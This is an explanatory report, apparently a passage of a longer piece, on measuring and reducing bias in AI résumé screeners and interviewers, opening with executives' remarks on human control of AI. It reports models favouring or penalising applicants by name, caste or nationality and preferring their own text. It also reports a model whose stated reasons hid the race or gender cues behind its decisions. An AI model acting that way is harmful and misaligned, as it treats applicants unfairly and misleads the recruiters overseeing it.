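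The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

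Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a drug. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

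The executives mostly say that AI should not govern. Their disagreement is harder to resolve when a task is also an exercise of public power. Software could handle the whole process of choosing the winner of a tender, for example, but that choice decides who receives public money. On 10 November Rama said that the aim of the Albanian system was procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, but a week later he said that humans would still make the decisions. Both could be true if the software does all the preparation and an official approves the result. The official's degree of control would then depend on whether they have the time, information and authority to reject the software's recommendation.

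## Ranking job applicants: how bias is measured and what audits find

Recruiters who use an AI model to screen job applications can't easily overrule it, because they may never read the résumés it turned down. If the model marks some applicants down because of their names, the recruiter still gets a shortlist of well-qualified people and has no reason to suspect a problem.

### From résumé to shortlist

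The employer gives the model a job description, the applicants' résumés and instructions for judging them. Depending on the instructions, the model returns a yes or no for each applicant, a score for each, or a ranking of them all. If it returns scores, applicants at or above a cut-off, such as 80 out of 100, go through.

Some systems use an embedding model instead of a chatbot. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, as in Cen and colleagues' election study, and the software shortlists the résumés whose numbers are closest to the numbers for the job description.

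Apart from applicants' names, the answer format can also affect how a model judges résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to judge 210 résumés they had created for 14 jobs, some with required qualifications removed and others with desirable ones added. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score for it from 72.0 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

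Scores separated strong résumés from weak ones better, but what a given score meant depended on the model. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An employer that changed models and kept its old cut-off could unintentionally become much stricter or more lenient.

### The paired résumé test and the impact ratio

In the main test of hiring bias, which predates chatbots, economists send employers matching résumés under names that suggest different groups, then count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American examples. In the first, published in 2004, applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The second, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of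 white names.

A paired résumé test of an AI model works the same way, except that the model replaces the employer and researchers can run tens of thousands of pairs. The résumés in a pair differ only in what the researchers changed, so that change must cause any consistent difference in the results.

Employers can calculate a simpler measure, the impact ratio, from their own records. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US regulators treat a ratio of 0.8 or less as a warning sign. The ratio doesn't distinguish bias from real differences in qualifications, and it depends heavily on how selective the employer is.

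Suppose two groups are equally qualified, but a model's scores for group A are on average 0.15 standard deviations higher than for group B. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. A cut-off that passes 5% of group B lies 1.645 standard deviations above that group's average, but only 1.495 above group A's. About 6.7% of group A will pass, so the impact ratio is 5 divided by 6.7, or 0.74. With other cut-offs, the same bias produces different ratios:

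| Share of group B that passes | Share of group A that passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 24.5% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.68 |

A company selling this model could truthfully report a ratio of 0.89 from a test that passed half the applicants, but an employer that interviewed one applicant in twenty would get a ratio below the warning level.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Which group passed more often depended on the passing score. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white ones. When a 4 also counted, white applicants passed more often, and when a 3 did too, the groups were nearly equal. Even with 801 applicants, the ratios between the groups' pass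 rates were too imprecise to show clearly which group the model favoured.

The researchers then ran a paired test, which kept the qualifications in each application fixed and changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Most of the eight models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than equally qualified men and white applicants.

### Audits from 2024 to 2026

The best-known early result was in the opposite direction. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They added names to the résumés, selected the 10% closest to each job description, and checked whether every group was equally represented.

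White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test. These percentages count tests, so they show how consistent the bias was but not how many applicants it would affect. The tests used embedding models, which produce no written judgement, so the result may not apply to a chatbot.

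An, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs out of 100 (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024). Work experience, education and skills were assigned at random, so each group should have received the same average score. Black women averaged 0.38 points more than white men and white women 0.22 more, while Black men averaged 0.30 less.

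Even these small average differences can matter to applicants near a cut-off, because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average difference of 0.38 points could mean that one applicant in 13 gained five points and the rest gained nothing. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

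The version of the study published in 2025 added four models from 2024. The researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most marked down Black men. The researchers estimate that this penalty could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States even if employers used the tools only for entry-level jobs. But the impact ratio might not be low enough to raise a warning. If 35% of white men pass, Black men's pass rate is about 0.92 times that of Black women.

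In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) repeatedly gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither sex had better CVs overall. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women to a statistically significant degree. Stating each candidate's gender on the CV raised the figure to 58.9%.

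The models chose the candidate whose CV came first 63.5% of the time, so being first helped a candidate about twice as much as having a woman's name.

Gao and colleagues ran the closest imitation of the economists' experiments. They used 6,006 real American job postings and about 24,000 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They asked 14 models whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview, and tested 13 of them for gender bias too. The results for six of the models show the range:

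| Model | Released | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points | Pairs in which only the Black or only the white candidate advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.1 for white names | 1.9 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | none detected | 5.8 for women | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.0 for Black names | 0.8 for women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 1.0 for Black names | 2.1 for women | 9.2% |
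| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | none detected | none detected | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.6 for Black names | 0.7 for women | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names, and the only one that favoured men. All 13 models from 2024 onwards either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 percentage points was larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment. But GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of all candidates, so the gap hardly changed anyone's chance of advancing. The model still rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones. Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare between screeners that accept very different shares of applicants.

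The most reassuring audit, *Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), tested three current models. It first confirmed that they gave better candidates higher scores, since a model that gave everyone the same score would pass any bias test. It then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a casual prompt and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. Race and gender bias stayed very small throughout. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the résumés had been built. The one model with downloadable weights also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

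### Why the results conflict

The obvious explanation is that models have changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first removed a bias in favour of white names, then overcorrected, and that models are now approaching neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, but the researchers tested only one model from before 2024 and could not examine the training.

Other studies of GPT-3.5 also disagree about which groups it favours. An and colleagues found that it favoured women, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured both women and minorities, while Gao and colleagues found the opposite for both groups. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies that used exactly the same version of the model, one of which found extensive race and gender bias while the other found none. If the same version can produce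 such different results, much of the disagreement must come from the tests.

One difference between audits is whether the model scores CVs separately or has to choose between them. When the 22 models Rozado tested scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage became negligible, and it was not statistically significant for any single model. We would expect this if the preference is weak. Two similar CVs can both get an 8, but a model that has to pick one may use the name to break the tie. Forced choices therefore exaggerate the bias in a system that scores applicants separately, but they are a fair test of one that uses a model to choose between finalists.

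A model that advances women more often than men can still estimate lower salaries for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. All five estimated higher salaries for the men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of them, GPT-4o mini, advanced women 1.9 percentage points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test. An employer that used it for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

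The researchers had also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", and this wording caused part of the salary gap. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect separate from this wording, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap.

Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Keita and colleagues note that they convey education, income and citizenship too, so a model that marks down a name may be reacting to social class. Names also differ in how common they are. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names instead, their result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Real applicants don't have equally common names, so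 the first list may better predict what they would experience, but the second shows that race is not the whole explanation.

The order of the résumés also affects which one a model picks. The models Rozado tested mostly preferred the first résumé, but all four that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an audit always listed the white candidate first, a preference for one position could look like a racial gap. Researchers and employers can avoid this by running every comparison in both orders.

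The last difference is how closely the prompt resembles a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added a real company's name, location and workplace culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

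The gap remained when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page that might have explained it. It also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. In every case the bias favoured Black candidates and women.

*Minimal But Conditional* used similar language a year later and found little effect. Newer models may be harder to influence, but the comparison can't show whether they are, because the two audits also used different prompts. An employer can't tell from either result how a model will behave with the employer's own job advert and instructions.

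### Arbitrary decisions behind a zero gap

Names can affect hiring decisions even when the average gap between groups is zero. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear racial gap, but in 1,775 of about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, it advanced one candidate and rejected the other. It advanced only the white candidate 871 times and only the Black candidate 904 times, so the differences almost cancelled out in the average. GPT-3.5, which is supposedly biased, treated the two candidates differently in fewer pairs.

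OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, a more extreme case, advanced only 13% of candidates, or about 6,200 people. For 2,803 of them, it rejected a counterpart with the same record and a different name. Qualifications can't explain these splits, though some may be random variation, since answers can vary even at temperature zero.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem in the summaries that models write for recruiters. Four models produced almost a million summaries, each with three sentences about the applicant's experience and one about how well it suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name, but the sentence about suitability varied slightly, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these differences made the decisions less stable but did not consistently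 favour any group.

An impact ratio compares only group totals, so it would miss decisions that change with the applicant's name if those changes cancel out in the totals. To detect them, an auditor has to count how often a decision changes when only the name is changed, then subtract how often it changes when the same application is rerun unaltered.

### Correction or unequal treatment

People disagree about whether a model that favours women or Black applicants is harmful. One view is that it partly corrects for exclusion elsewhere. Field experiments show that human employers have favoured white applicants, so a model that leans slightly the other way could bring Black applicants' overall chances closer to equal. An and colleagues called the higher scores for women and minorities "pro-social" and thought such a system could reduce gender bias in hiring. Wilson and Caliskan cite the argument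 that a real solution must account for imbalances of power in society, which treating all groups as the same does not do.

The opposing view is that this is plain unequal treatment. Gao and colleagues write that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. A white man the model rejects has the same record as the woman it advances, and may have done nothing to benefit from past discrimination. Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes the underlying question as how to balance fairness for individuals with fairness across groups.

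Audits can't settle which of these values should take priority, but they show that the bias is poorly targeted as a correction. In An and colleagues' study, it helped white women and hurt Black men. The models Rozado tested favoured women most in professions that already employ many women, and least in jobs such as carpentry. Someone who wants to correct past exclusion would presumably want the reverse.

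The audits also suggest a limit to how much the bias harms men and white applicants. Gao and colleagues found no gap larger than 1.6 percentage points in the four 2026 models they tested. But Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps in realistic conditions, and an employer would not know which result applied to its own system without testing it. Neither side has much reason to want a preference that nobody chose and that changes with the prompt.

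### Removing names

The simplest remedy is to remove names from résumés before the model reads them. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label to men and women equally often, the gender gap disappeared. The models slightly favored the label "Candidate A", choosing it 52.3% of the time.

Rozado's résumés contained no other signs of gender, but real ones do. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that words such as "cared" appear more often in women's résumés and words such as "repaired" in men's. Résumés can also indicate race without a name. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer could delete these details too, but a résumé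 without colleges or descriptions of past work would be of little use.

Education can also be a source of bias in itself. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested several generations of models for bias related to gender, race and education. It found that the models became better at matching people to jobs, but implicit biases persisted.

Removing names also makes a paired name test useless. A model that never receives the names must treat both versions of the résumé alike, even if it marks down everyone from a historically Black college. An employer that removes names would have to test for bias by changing other details, such as colleges or memberships.

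Software that removes names from résumés has to remove them from every one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some models scored the ones with names higher, while others scored them lower. If the software missed a few names, those applicants could have an advantage or disadvantage regardless of their race or gender.

### Telling the model to be fair

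Instructions to avoid bias are easy to add, and they work in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, but all the gaps they found when prompts included company details appeared despite these instructions. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow American anti-discrimination guidelines, and the disparities remained. An and colleagues got similar results whether or not the job posting included an equal-opportunity statement.

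Asking the models to reason before deciding helped only sometimes. It removed the bias that details about Meta had caused, but the bias returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That is a normal instruction for a popular employer. Strict cut-offs also magnify any bias in the scores, as the worked example of the impact ratio shows.

The model's stated reasons do not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter reading one of these explanations would see a sensible comment about skills or experience, and could discover the bias only by submitting the résumé again under another name.

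### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the model many texts about people of different groups and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents a trait such as gender. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.

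While the model reads a résumé, the software replaces each activation v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far the activation lies along the gender direction. If women's texts average 3 and men's average 1, the midpoint is 2. The software moves a résumé at 2.8 and another at 0.9 to 2, and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. It does this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

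In four models with downloadable weights, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually to less than 1. One of the four was Mistral Small, which had shown the 11-point gap. The method also reduced the bias from college memberships, although the researchers had found the directions using texts that stated race and gender or signalled them through names. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

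The change did little damage to most of the models. On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the four lost about one percentage point or less, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In tests where there had been no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is the most promising of the three remedies, but the evidence covers only Black and white candidates and men and women. Someone would have to find a separate direction for age, disability or each additional ethnic group, and a model may not represent each of these as a single direction. The prompts also left out detailed job descriptions, which are central to real screening. The method needs access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses ChatGPT or Claude would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

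## Screening tools in real use, in the United States and elsewhere

Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people applying for jobs played online games from pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to large employers. The games measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The software then either recommended each applicant to the employer or did not. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of these recommendations. The records contain real applicants' results, whereas audits with invented résumés can only suggest how a tool would treat applicants.

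The pymetrics tools were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories and are an older technology than language models. The company trained one for each job to tell the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random players. The classifier then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 got a recommendation. The study's percentages don't apply to a chatbot that reads résumés. However, the researchers could follow one person's applications to several employers, which earlier audits could not do.

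### 1,746 jobs and one vendor

The records cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, or about 2,400 applications per position. The software did not recommend 41.8% of all applications, and recruiters probably never looked at most of those.

Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the warning level of 0.8. But US guidance applies the ratio to each job separately, because a vendor whose software favoured white applicants for finance jobs and Black applicants for warehouse jobs could look fair overall.

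When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of positions had both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants. The figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white ones. These percentages are adjusted for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes these as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%. If the software had recommended applications from both groups at the same rate as those from the most-selected group, it would have recommended about 40,800 more of them.

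The summary also says the tools increase racial bias. The study can't show this, because it included no comparable jobs where employers screened applicants without the software, and some of the gaps may reflect real differences in suitability. Still, the games contain no names or colleges, and pymetrics aimed to remove such gaps from every model before an employer used it. Outside researchers had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the company had constrained them in this way. A tool can evidently pass a fairness check in development and fail it in use, perhaps because the people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the company's test data.

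About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions where too few applicants stated it, so they think they undercounted the affected positions. But if people who state their race differ from those who don't, the percentages could be too high or too low.

### Rejected everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that if employers' screening systems share components, more people will fail everywhere they apply. Employers can share a vendor without knowing it, and a few vendors are very large. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used HireVue's software.

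Pymetrics used 42 models for more than one company each, so a second application could get exactly the same score as the first. This affected few people, and more often different models scored the same game results. The company stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at several employers.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Among people who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. For every number of applications, the actual rate was also higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which allows for differences between positions.

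Some of this overlap would occur without shared software, because a weak applicant is likely to fail at several employers that judge separately. To address this, the researchers looked at the American field experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications and found that rejections were close to independent. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, so employers had few weak candidates to agree on. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the overlap at pymetrics came from the shared vendor.

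In a simulation, researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have had to apply for about 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Employers that all use one general-purpose language model would share even more than pymetrics's clients did, because pymetrics trained its models for particular jobs. Differences in the employers' prompts and job descriptions might reduce the overlap, but measuring by how much would require records like these.

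### Whether the tools pick good workers

Software that chose applicants at random would recommend every group at about the same rate but would be useless to the employer. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the pymetrics models chose better applicants than random selection would, because they had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs.

The training method is a reason for caution. A classifier that selects people who play the games like current staff helps only if the employer picked good staff as examples and the way they play is related to their work. The researchers cite some studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led to better hires, but they also cite critics who doubt that game scores predict success at work.

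To judge a tool, an employer needs to know what happens after people are hired. An experiment in the Philippines measured this for a language model that interviewed applicants but did not rank them.

### AI interviews in the Philippines

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff for large American and European companies. The firm's AI interviewer, Anna, combined a language model with software that recognizes and produces speech. Anna followed the same question guide as the firm's recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

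The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, to Anna, or to a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardized test. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the random assignment covered 67,056 applications, and the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660.

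Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by humans, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. About half of the firm's recruiters had predicted worse retention, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

The same article says that among people who started work, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for a month. In the paper, that figure applies to people who had accepted an offer. Since starts rose by 18% and one-month stays by 17%, people who started were about equally likely to stay in both groups. The AI interviews let the firm fill more jobs but apparently did not find more loyal workers. This still benefited the firm and the extra people it hired. A month is a short test, but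 Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in the revised version that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

The researchers think the AI interviews drew out more relevant information. These interviews covered more topics on average, and 42% met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of human ones. Another possible explanation is that recruiters were stricter about their own conversations than about Anna's, since in the human group they judged only interviews they had conducted themselves. But if they had simply been lenient with Anna's applicants, we would expect the extra hires to leave sooner.

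When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Applicants found Anna less natural than human interviewers but rated its interviews about as highly overall. After AI interviews, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after human interviews. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

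Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which applicants choose their interviewer. In the model, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if the firm treats their choice as a clue to their ability. If the firm ignores the choice, applicants gain and the firm loses.

Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume jobs with a structured interview, so the results offer little evidence about hiring surgeons or managers. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the firm had no part in the analysis.

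### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

The AI gave PSG's recruiters an interview but no recommendation. Other systems do make a recommendation and rely on a person to correct it. In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), which cites that survey, tested how much protection this review provides.

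Researchers asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five male candidates for an interview, with four minutes to read the résumés. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who left him out had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. They simulated the AI recommendations and based the moderately biased ones on how real embedding models had ranked the résumés.

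For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate, and were only slightly less biased than the AI when it was extreme. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended none. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand, as in some workplace training, seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

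Participants were choosing between equally good candidates with a minute for each, so using the AI's recommendation to break the tie was not unreasonable. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate, and most participants had little or no experience of hiring. But near-ties are common on real shortlists, and a recruiter who sees a handful of recommendations at a time is unlikely to notice a bias in them. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people reduce or amplify an algorithm's bias. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for testing the recommendations for bias.

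### Résumés written by a language model

Applicants use language models too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the opening summary of each résumé, leaving everything else unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger one.

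After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the researchers estimated the major models' bias towards their own summaries at 67% to 82%. This bias is the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the human one, so a model with a bias of 82% picks its own 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés.

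For some models, what the researchers call self-preference seems to be a preference for AI-written text in general. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently favour their own summaries over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did, with a bias towards its own of 69% when compared with Llama's and 28% when compared with GPT-4o's.

The models compared only the summaries, so the effect may be smaller when a model reads a whole résumé. Adjusting fully for quality is also hard, because measures such as sentence length and tone can't capture everything that makes a summary better. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or having them vote together with smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. The models date from the GPT-4o generation, so an employer using a newer one would need to repeat the test. The bias disadvantages anyone who writes without the right tool,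 so an audit of race or gender would not detect it.

### Caste and interview style in India

In India, employers and auditors also have to consider caste. Field experiments there have found that private employers discriminate by caste, and a model could learn the same bias from what people write. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. They put 80 names on each résumé and had four models score each version.

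The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but some individual scores were far apart. GPT-OSS-120B scored a software résumé missing two required qualifications at 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". DeepSeek V4 Pro scored a surgeon's résumé at 30 under "Rahul Damor" and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". The lower-scoring surname in both pairs was from the protected group, but in another case the applicant from that group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common such gaps are.

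Roy and colleagues cite two other studies whose results differ. In one, models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. The other, *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), put names signalling different castes, regions and genders into transcripts of 50 Indian interviews. GPT-4o's scores did not change significantly with caste or with whether the name was North or South Indian.

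The same study found a much larger difference between countries. The researchers recorded interviews with 100 job seekers from India and 100 from the UK and Ireland, transcribed them with speech-recognition software and removed all names and places. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the Indian transcripts clearly lower for hireability, the impression the person made and storytelling. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK and Irish ones. After the researchers controlled for vocabulary, sentence length and similar features, the UK and Irish transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability.

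The difference may have causes other than bias. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. Everyone in the British group also spoke English as a first language. Having recruiters from both countries score the same transcripts would show whether the models scored more harshly than people would. But whatever the cause, an international employer that used these scores would turn away more of the Indian group, and an audit that changed only names would not detect the difference.

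### Errors in transcribing accents

Speech recognition adds a risk that a résumé test can't detect. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) cites earlier work in which software for video interviews made more mistakes with non-standard accents. In its own experiment, errors in subtitles made viewers rate both the speaker and the content lower. The drop was the same for speakers with standard and non-standard American accents. Applicants with non-standard accents would still lose more overall, because the software makes more mistakes with their speech.

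A language model that scores only the transcript can't check it against the audio for transcription errors. In the Indian interviews, a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found mostly errors in names, which the researchers had removed anyway, but they could not rule out that smaller errors had affected the scores. An employer could test for this by having people correct a sample of transcripts from each accent group, then comparing the scores for the original and corrected versions.

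### Migrants and religious minorities in Europe

In Germany, researchers have found persistent discrimination against applicants with Turkish names. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tests for this in German résumés using 40 names, ten for each combination of sex and German or Turkish origin. The first names come from records of people born in 1985, to match the applicants' stated age. A name popular two generations ago might make a model treat an applicant as older, and an auditor could mistake that for ethnic bias.

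Whether a test detects religious bias also depends on the candidate it describes. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, describes a project manager with the right experience and a successful product launch, but only an in-house certificate where the employer would prefer a formal one. A score of 3 or 4 out of 5 would be reasonable. If a model regularly gives 3 to applicants with Muslim names and 4 to others, it is treating them unequally. If the candidate were obviously excellent, the model might give a 5 whatever the name, and the bias would not show.

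*Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could often infer applicants' ethnic background from a résumé even without the identifying details. Any shared effect on minority applicants' scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, which is reassuring. But most models shortlisted every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions could provide almost no evidence of bias or its absence.

### What a test with American names leaves out

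Résumés in Germany and Japan often include a photograph and a date of birth, and in some countries they also state marital status. American employers generally discourage all three. A photograph can reveal ethnicity, approximate age and religious dress even when the name is removed. A birth date gives the applicant's age, which an American screener would have to infer from graduation years. Age bias is already at issue in the United States in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. An auditor can adapt the paired test by changing only the photograph, the birth date or the marital status.

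Gao and colleagues' audit compared distinctively Black and white American names, so its results cover only those two groups. A model could treat them equally and still give lower scores to applicants with Turkish surnames, because developers may have corrected a bias that American researchers measure without looking for the other. A biased result in the United States also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair in India.

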